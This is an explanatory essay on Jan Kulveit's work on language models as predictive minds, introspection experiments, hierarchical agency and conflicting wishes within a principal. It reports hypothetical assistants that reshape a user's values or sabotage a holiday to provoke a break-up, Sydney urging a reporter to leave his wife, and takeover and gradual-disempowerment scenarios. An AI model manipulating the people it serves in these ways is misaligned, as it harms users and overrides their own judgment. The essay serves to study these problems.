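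Kulveit and colleagues used the same comparison to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Fictional worlds would seem as real as current affairs to someone who could only hear, and who overheard conversations that switched at random every few minutes between different years, settings and speakers. If they heard about a woman drawing her sword against heretics, they couldn't tell whether it was history, a fantasy story or a video game. A language model also receives its own output as input, with nothing to mark which text it produced. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that something else is causing their movements.

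Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues had argued that animals and language models differ fundamentally, because animals learn by acting, which gives their knowledge its meaning. Kulveit and colleagues answered that language models act too, since people publish their text, carry out their plans and connect them to other software. In 2023, however, language models hardly perceived the results. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but developers trained new models only about once a year, and the training data contained little of what the previous models had caused. Filan pointed out that a language model already sees each word it produces before it chooses the next. Kulveit agreed that this is a loop, but compared it to a short-term memory that leaves nothing behind, because it does not change the model's weights.

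Kulveit and colleagues forecast that developers would close the loop because customers wanted models that could adapt and act independently. Models would then become more self-aware. They would also develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. The argument for self-awareness was that acting is a quick way to locate oneself. Someone who sees a building only through dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by looking for their own hair colour, but waving a hand is easier.

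### The forecasts in 2026

The forecast about developers was largely right. Models now run code, receive the errors and try again, and text by and about language models has become a large part of the training data. In *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (April 2026), Kulveit describes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful actions, as a process where the model acts and perceives the results. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* likewise treats a model's outputs as actions that, together with their consequences, close a loop with its environment. But much of this feedback occurs in training environments and within single tasks, whereas in the tightest loop in *Predictive Minds*, models learn continuously from their users. Commercial demand for agents was also a good reason to expect these changes, even without a theory of the brain.

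The evidence on self-awareness is harder to interpret. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which Kulveit co-wrote, tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, could detect interference with its internal activity. The researchers found a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as cats, and added it while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The words of the exchange were the same with or without the injection, so any clue had to come from the model's stored internal results.

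At first, the injection raised the probability that the model answered yes only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. With the most favourable prompt, readings from inside the model often identified which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The readings were almost always right for programming but never for cats or bread. The signal was strongest a few layers before the output and then faded, so a model's answers can understate how much information about the injection is present inside it.

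Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking. Under some prompts, injection also shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than answers about introspection. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. The paper also cites Singh and colleagues (2026), who found that models cannot reliably distinguish such injections from matched changes to their input. This suggests that the models detect anomalies in general. Anthropic has reported that models have some privileged access to their learned behaviours, but often describe themselves unreliably.

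None of this directly tests the 2023 forecast that self-awareness would grow as the loop tightened, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not vary the loop. The closest evidence they cite is from Macar and colleagues (2026), who found that the ability is absent in models trained only to predict text and emerges in later training. During that later training, models begin to act and receive feedback, as the forecast requires, but developers also teach them how an assistant talks about itself, which might explain the change equally well.

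*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* responds to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which sets out the view that models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A model can also answer as John F. Kennedy, and Lindsey asked what makes the Assistant different. Kulveit answers that the Assistant persona fits the model's real situation, since it really does have users, memory files and code to run. A model that believed it was Kennedy could not sign a cheque, and would find that it knew nearly every programming language. He predicts that it would be fairly difficult to get a model trained on a lot of coding tasks to see itself as a 1960s president by telling it that it is Kennedy.

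No one seems to have run this experiment. A commenter objected that Kulveit conflates the model with the character it plays. The model could know that it is a language model and still play Kennedy, so accurate self-knowledge would not have to favour the Assistant. Kulveit acknowledges that studies of models' internals have not found clear signals that separate the two characters, but he doesn't find those studies persuasive. He expects the difference to appear mainly in how accurately a model predicts its own behaviour, which researchers could measure.

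There is little evidence for the third forecast, a drive to make the world fit predictions. AI agents do change things in the world, but developers have trained them to complete tasks, which is enough to explain the behaviour. A test would need models that see the consequences of their outputs but receive no reward for them. Kulveit had suggested on AXRP that later training partly fixes a model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, somewhat as evolution fixed expectations about body temperature. Filan replied that people can undo safety training for under $100, so those beliefs can hardly be that fundamental. Kulveit agreed that they are much shallower, because humans build their whole model of the world around their fixed expectations, whereas developers add a language model's fixed beliefs at the end of training.

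### Several agents of limited rationality

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Kulveit co-wrote, extends the idea to several agents. Each has a model of what will happen and a biased model of what it would like to happen, and acts to reduce the divergence between them. The agents are in equilibrium when none can lower its own free energy by changing only its own behaviour. In a game with one move each, an agent chooses an action with probability proportional to the action's habitual probability times e<sup>βu</sup>, where u is the action's expected utility. If two actions are equally habitual and have utilities of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and over 99 per cent when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for perfectly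 rational players. The paper proves that an equilibrium always exists in one-move games, but whether one exists in longer games with hidden information remains open. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) found that free energy at equilibrium need not be at its lowest for the group as a whole.

In physics, β is the inverse of temperature, so a less rational agent resembles a hotter system. *A unified theory of emergent equilibrium phenomena in active and passive matter* (2022) calls temperature and free energy "meaningless and awkward" in social and economic systems, and starts from each agent's utility instead. This objection is mostly about vocabulary, since β has a clear meaning as a measure of rationality. Kulveit also takes from statistical mechanics the broader lesson that the pattern of interactions in a large system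 can matter more than the details of its parts. He compares this to a court, whose procedures work without anyone knowing what coffee the judge likes.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

The main objection to active inference is that it can explain any behaviour after the fact. If someone walks into the sea, a theorist can say that they expected to be wet. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* presents this flexibility as an advantage. It shows that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the theory's descriptive assumptions can in principle be rewritten as active inference, and recommends using the theory to compare the assumptions of more specific models. That is useful, but the theory can't be used to predict behaviour until someone specifies which expectations are fixed.

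Kulveit concedes much of this. He told AXRP that reinforcement learning is just as general, that the equations are compatible, and that his preference for active inference may be partly aesthetic. His practical reason is that reinforcement learning explains little about the long first stage of a language model's training, when there is no reward. He is also unsure whether Friston's attempt to explain all living things goes too far. He hopes for something like a physics of intelligent systems, which he thinks would give alignment a better chance than a collection of rules of thumb. He compares the theory's current state to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still confused about which formulations were equivalent, and argues that its messiness is not strong evidence that it is wrong.

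That is a fair answer to the charge of messiness, but critics also want successful predictions, and quantum mechanics in the 1920s already accounted for the spectrum of hydrogen. Kulveit's closest equivalent is a modest forecast that he also described to AXRP. If language models learn who they are from text about language models, most should guess by default that they are ChatGPT, and many did. His prediction about the Kennedy model is bolder because a single training run could disprove it, but it relies more on general principles of inference than on free energy.

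## Agents composed of other agents, from companies to minds

People often predict what a company will do by asking what it wants, and they predict what its employees will do in the same way. These wants can conflict, as when an employee wants a promotion that the company would rather give to someone else. Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for situations in which it is useful to describe both a whole (the superagent) and its parts (the subagents) as agents.

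The definition relies on Dennett's intentional stance. Kulveit told AXRP that he counts something as an agent if it can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of beliefs and goals. Saying that a cat is chasing a mouse takes a few words, whereas a physical description of the cat would be enormous. For *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he had Anthropic's model Claude interview him about the idea, and Claude suggested several cases to test it on.

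The people in a random crowd, such as shoppers in a shopping centre, each have goals, but asking what the crowd wants predicts almost nothing. A company's staff are agents, and so is the company, since it can follow one strategy for decades while its staff come and go. A human mind is plainly an agent, but it is less clear whether its parts are. Kulveit thinks of himself as having parts that want different things, such as to reduce the risks from AI, to drink good tea and to spend time with his partner.

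The test doesn't give a sharp boundary. If a fire starts in the shopping centre, "the crowd wants to get out" becomes a short and accurate description, although nobody is coordinating anything. Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from several agents in the same place. The answer may also depend on the observer, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A commenter on the ACS announcement gave the example of a three-layer neural network, which could be one agent or three agents that pass messages to one another, with identical training either way. Kulveit replied that fluid boundaries follow naturally from defining agents by the intentional stance.

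### The missing mathematics

Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries, and gives exact meanings to words like threat, cooperation and defection. ACS calls this tradition "horizontal" and claims that no similarly good mathematics exists for the "vertical" relation between a whole and its parts.

Kulveit uses cults to show what a description of goals can miss. Cult members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants, so everyone's goals appear almost perfectly aligned. In his view, the problem is that the cult gains agency at its members' expense, until they behave a little like robots carrying out its strategy. Belonging to a family that works well, by contrast, makes each member more capable. Some conflicts involve more than two levels, as when a team and its company compete for the loyalty of the same employees.

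Kulveit compares the present understanding of agents composed of other agents to the understanding of conflict and cooperation before game theory. Generals, gamblers, chess players and moralists all knew something about the subject, but few of them would have expected mathematics to help. Kulveit suspects that a common structure similarly underlies what people know about companies, states and minds. The comparison is a reason to look for a mathematical theory of that structure, but it is hardly evidence that one exists, because plenty of vague ideas have never become mathematics. Kulveit told AXRP that the project is "a bit of a moonshot".

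Kulveit has said that a successful theory would represent a whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object, so that the same equations still apply when the whole is part of something larger. Those objects would have to represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a company's goal of having more loyal employees. The theory would also have to be rich enough to describe real situations, including those where levels conflict or hold different beliefs.

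Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and similar procedures, mainly studies how a rule combines individuals' preferences into a collective decision. The result is typically something like a contract, which is a different type of object from the voters, and the theory cannot easily describe a collective that wants to change them. It also usually assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world.

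A theorem by Andrew Critch drops that last assumption. It concerns a machine that serves several people with different beliefs, under a policy that can't be changed to make one of them better off without making another worse off. Over time, such a policy must give priority to whoever predicts the machine's observations best. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) call this a "somewhat cruel" way to treat the parts of a mind. If the parts have limited computing power, those with simple values have more of it left for prediction, so those with complex values would tend to lose priority.

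Influence in a market runs both ways, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. Some models of reasoning therefore treat a mind as a market. Filan described one to Kulveit in which tiny agents bid in an auction to control what the whole does next. Kulveit objects that trade is too narrow a form of interaction. Employees also advise and sometimes sabotage one another, and allowing even a few deals outside the market changes how it behaves. He also worries that richer or cleverer parts would drive out the rest. Filan pointed out that the auction model prevents this by giving every agent some money, so that even an unlucky one can eventually bid again.

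Cartesian Frames, a formalism by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, offers flexible ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment. Kulveit likes the approach but says that its objects represent actions better than beliefs or goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, because it expresses goals as a kind of belief and lets predictions pass up and down a hierarchy. He would eventually like a theory that defines precisely what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. He contrasts such kindness with the "internal dictatorship" of people who suppress many of their own motivations.

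### When the parts disagree

In alignment research, the principal is the person or group that an AI should serve. Many alignment proposals assume that the principal wants one consistent set of things. Kulveit calls a principal self-unaligned when its parts want conflicting things, so that there is no single answer to what it wants. The ACS model of such a principal has three components: parts with different wants, a shared world model, and a rule, such as a vote, that combines the wants into actions.

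A standard voting paradox illustrates the problem. Suppose three parts of a woman's mind rank the ways she could spend Saturday.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Work | Exercise | Friends |
| Health | Exercise | Friends | Work |
| Sociability | Friends | Work | Exercise |

Work beats exercise by two votes to one, exercise beats friends by two to one, and friends beat work by two to one. Whatever she chooses, two of her three parts would prefer something else. Because the parts share a world model, they agree on the facts, so more information would not break the cycle.

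Suppose she asks an AI system to plan the day she wants. Kulveit and Hadshar give several things "the day she wants" could mean, including the output of her own rule for combining wants. If that rule puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, her plan would depend on the order of the votes. Starting with work against exercise leads to a day with friends, exercise against friends leads to work, and friends against work leads to exercise.

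"What she wants" could instead mean what her parts want, but they want three different days. It could also mean the choice made by a better rule, one that never makes a part worse off without helping another. That condition rules out none of the days, because each is some part's favourite. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second ties them at three points each. If ambition counts double, work wins with five points, but the rankings give no basis for deciding how much ambition should count.

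An AI system could also remove the problem by changing her, for example by persuading the health part to prefer work to friends. Work would then beat both other options, and her wishes would be consistent. ACS warned in 2022 that an apparently well-aligned AI might have an incentive to do this, since a principal who wants one thing is easier to serve. ACS considers such pressure on people dangerous and poorly understood.

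Kulveit and Hadshar use two imagined assistants to show how different approaches can go wrong. One follows the user's stated request to become more productive, and does so by making the user care less about friends, family, sport and art. The other is asked to book a nice holiday for the user and their partner. It simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. A system could also learn a model of the whole person, then extend that person's thinking. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the result to depend heavily on which parts of the person are easiest to represent, and on how each part changes with more computing power.

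Their real example is Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* reporter in 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. He presumably didn't want to leave her, but he did want a sensational story, which he got. Microsoft wanted the chatbot to be engaging but also to avoid offending anyone. A commenter, Mazianni, added that the reporter had introduced Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow" self and asked the chatbot to play along. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that nearly any behaviour can count as aligned if nobody has specified how to handle conflicting wishes, but they don't conclude that Sydney was well aligned. A developer can settle some conflicts by ranking the company above the user, but this doesn't help when the user's own wishes conflict.

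Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit says it addresses the right problem, but nobody has written down its equations. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested a simpler target, which is to obey instructions and do no damage. Kulveit replied that almost every action risks some damage, so a strict reading could require the AI to do nothing.

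Charlie Steiner was less troubled by the lack of a unique answer. People have preferences about their own preferences, and reflecting on these could lead them to several stable results. Steiner thinks many of these results would be good, so what matters is a process of reflection that we trust. Kulveit answered that he was mainly concerned about processes nobody understands. He would expect a reasonable result from people who deliberated in isolation for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that each decided how to train the next. Steiner accepted this, so they disagreed less than it first appeared, and both need an account of which processes deserve trust.

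### Institutions, economies and ideas

Kulveit argued on AXRP that superagents such as states and companies treat people well partly because they rely on human brains for much of their thinking. If they gradually moved that thinking to AI, they could remain powerful while the people in them lost influence. He supported this with an idea from political science, that countries rich in oil or diamonds tend to be less democratic because their governments depend less on their citizens. Filan named Norway and Australia as exceptions. Kulveit replied that the order may matter, because a country that already has decent institutions when it becomes rich in resources may keep them. If so, the comparison gives less cause for worry about countries that already have decent institutions when AI replaces much of their labour.

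*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit wrote with five co-authors, applies the argument to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on their work and participation. The paper argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence without a sudden seizure of power. The systems also affect one another, so companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to shape laws that would otherwise protect people.

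In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit uses cultural evolution to explain the spread of successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or at least acceptable. Kulveit suggests that people find the dangers of AI painful to think about, so ideas that present replacement as noble or inevitable spread more easily. This may explain why the view spreads, but it leaves open whether it is true, since true ideas can also be comforting.

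### One alignment problem or many

ACS calls the boundary between two systems with different goals an alignment interface. These interfaces exist between an AI and its developers, and among companies, governments and the public. Researchers often study one interface in isolation, but ACS expects the alignment problems at different interfaces to interact strongly. For example, even a narrow AI system could disrupt politics if it were good at modelling and persuading people.

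Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the interface between developers and one AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. He wrote that nobody had a plan for building a very intelligent system that would not kill everyone, and that people could not use political skill to come up with one. He thought putting all the interfaces in one diagram encouraged people to work on easier problems and imagine they were helping with the hard one.

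Kulveit traced the disagreement to different expectations about how AI will develop. He expects mostly continuous progress, in which even the strongest AI system remains weaker than the rest of the world combined, and the rest of the world resists a takeover. In that world, politics would already be very strange, and AIs might be doing much of the work on alignment and on negotiation between institutions. He thought mathematics could help there, much as the mathematics of deterrence helped prevent nuclear war.

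Two commenters disputed this diagnosis. One had reacted much as Yudkowsky did but did not think the disagreement was about continuity. Another said that Kulveit had used "continuity" to cover several independent claims, including that AI would advance slowly and that systems too weak to be dangerous could still help with alignment.

Yudkowsky is right that choosing between a person's conflicting wishes is of little use if developers cannot make an AI pursue a chosen aim. But in the Saturday example, which involves only one person and one AI, even a perfectly obedient system would have no single answer to follow. Someone can think the control problem is more urgent and still accept that conflicting wishes are a separate problem.

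A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* asked if the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that the top layer need not be the most powerful. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is a superagent made up of its members, but not a very strong one. His reply answers the question if "top" means the whole group rather than whoever is in charge. If one agent held most of the power, its aims would matter most wherever it sat in the hierarchy.

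The same commenter worried that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, which in economics and psychology describes only parts of a system. Kulveit answered that exact definitions should hold up better as AI becomes more intelligent. For example, developers could train a model to minimise a measured difference between two probability distributions, or tell it in words to make what it reads less surprising. The verbal instruction depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and training it hard on that interpretation could produce something far from what people intended.

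The commenter also objected that a single mind is not usefully described as several agents, and said that computer scientists like the idea much more than neuroscientists do. Under Kulveit's definition this is an empirical question, because parts are subagents only if treating them as agents makes them easier to predict. His argument about self-unaligned people rests on a weaker assumption. Kulveit and Hadshar say that the parts may only sometimes be usefully represented as agents, and the voting cycle requires only that the parts have conflicting preferences.

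The claim that the mathematics is missing also needs qualification, because organisational economists already use game theory to study how firms relate to their employees, managers and contractors, as a commenter on the ACS announcement pointed out. ACS had acknowledged partial answers in economics, sociology and evolutionary biology, so its claim is that nobody has a general theory. The commenter added that the economists' problems also remain unsolved, perhaps because the systems are too complex for simple solutions.

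### Formal progress since 2024

No one appears to have published a theory that meets Kulveit's requirements. The nearest result from ACS is *Free-Energy Equilibria*, which concerns agents of limited rationality but describes relations on only one level. In 2024, Kulveit told AXRP that the group was spending most of its time on that kind of theory and on experiments in which language models negotiate. One setting was a car sale, where the buyer's AI assistant should not give in when the seller's assistant insists that the deal is too good to miss. In an undated comment on the group's plans, Kulveit described closely coordinated work on the psychology of language models, with looser links to work on gradual disempowerment.

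Others have worked on parts of the problem. Micah Carroll described his research on reward functions that change, and that AI systems can influence, as a formal account of some of the ways people are not self-aligned. Kulveit recommends Richard Ngo's *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, which explores treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. The essay proposes a research direction rather than a finished formalism.

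A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* sketched a small model of when a group has intentions of its own. In the model, an observer can attribute intent to a choice if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. If both flip, each player's choice can make sense individually. For example, a player might believe that the other will outguess any definite choice, which would make flipping the best option.

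The pair has no collective intent, however, because flipping can never be the single best choice for the pair. Two flips make all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely, so their expected value is the average of the four, and at least one definite combination must be at least as good as that average. If both choose heads, the pair does have collective intent, because an observer can suppose that it wanted two heads. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and was not convinced that hierarchy is the right framing, but thought knowing exactly when a group counts as one agent might show that alignment researchers can treat a person as a single agent after all.
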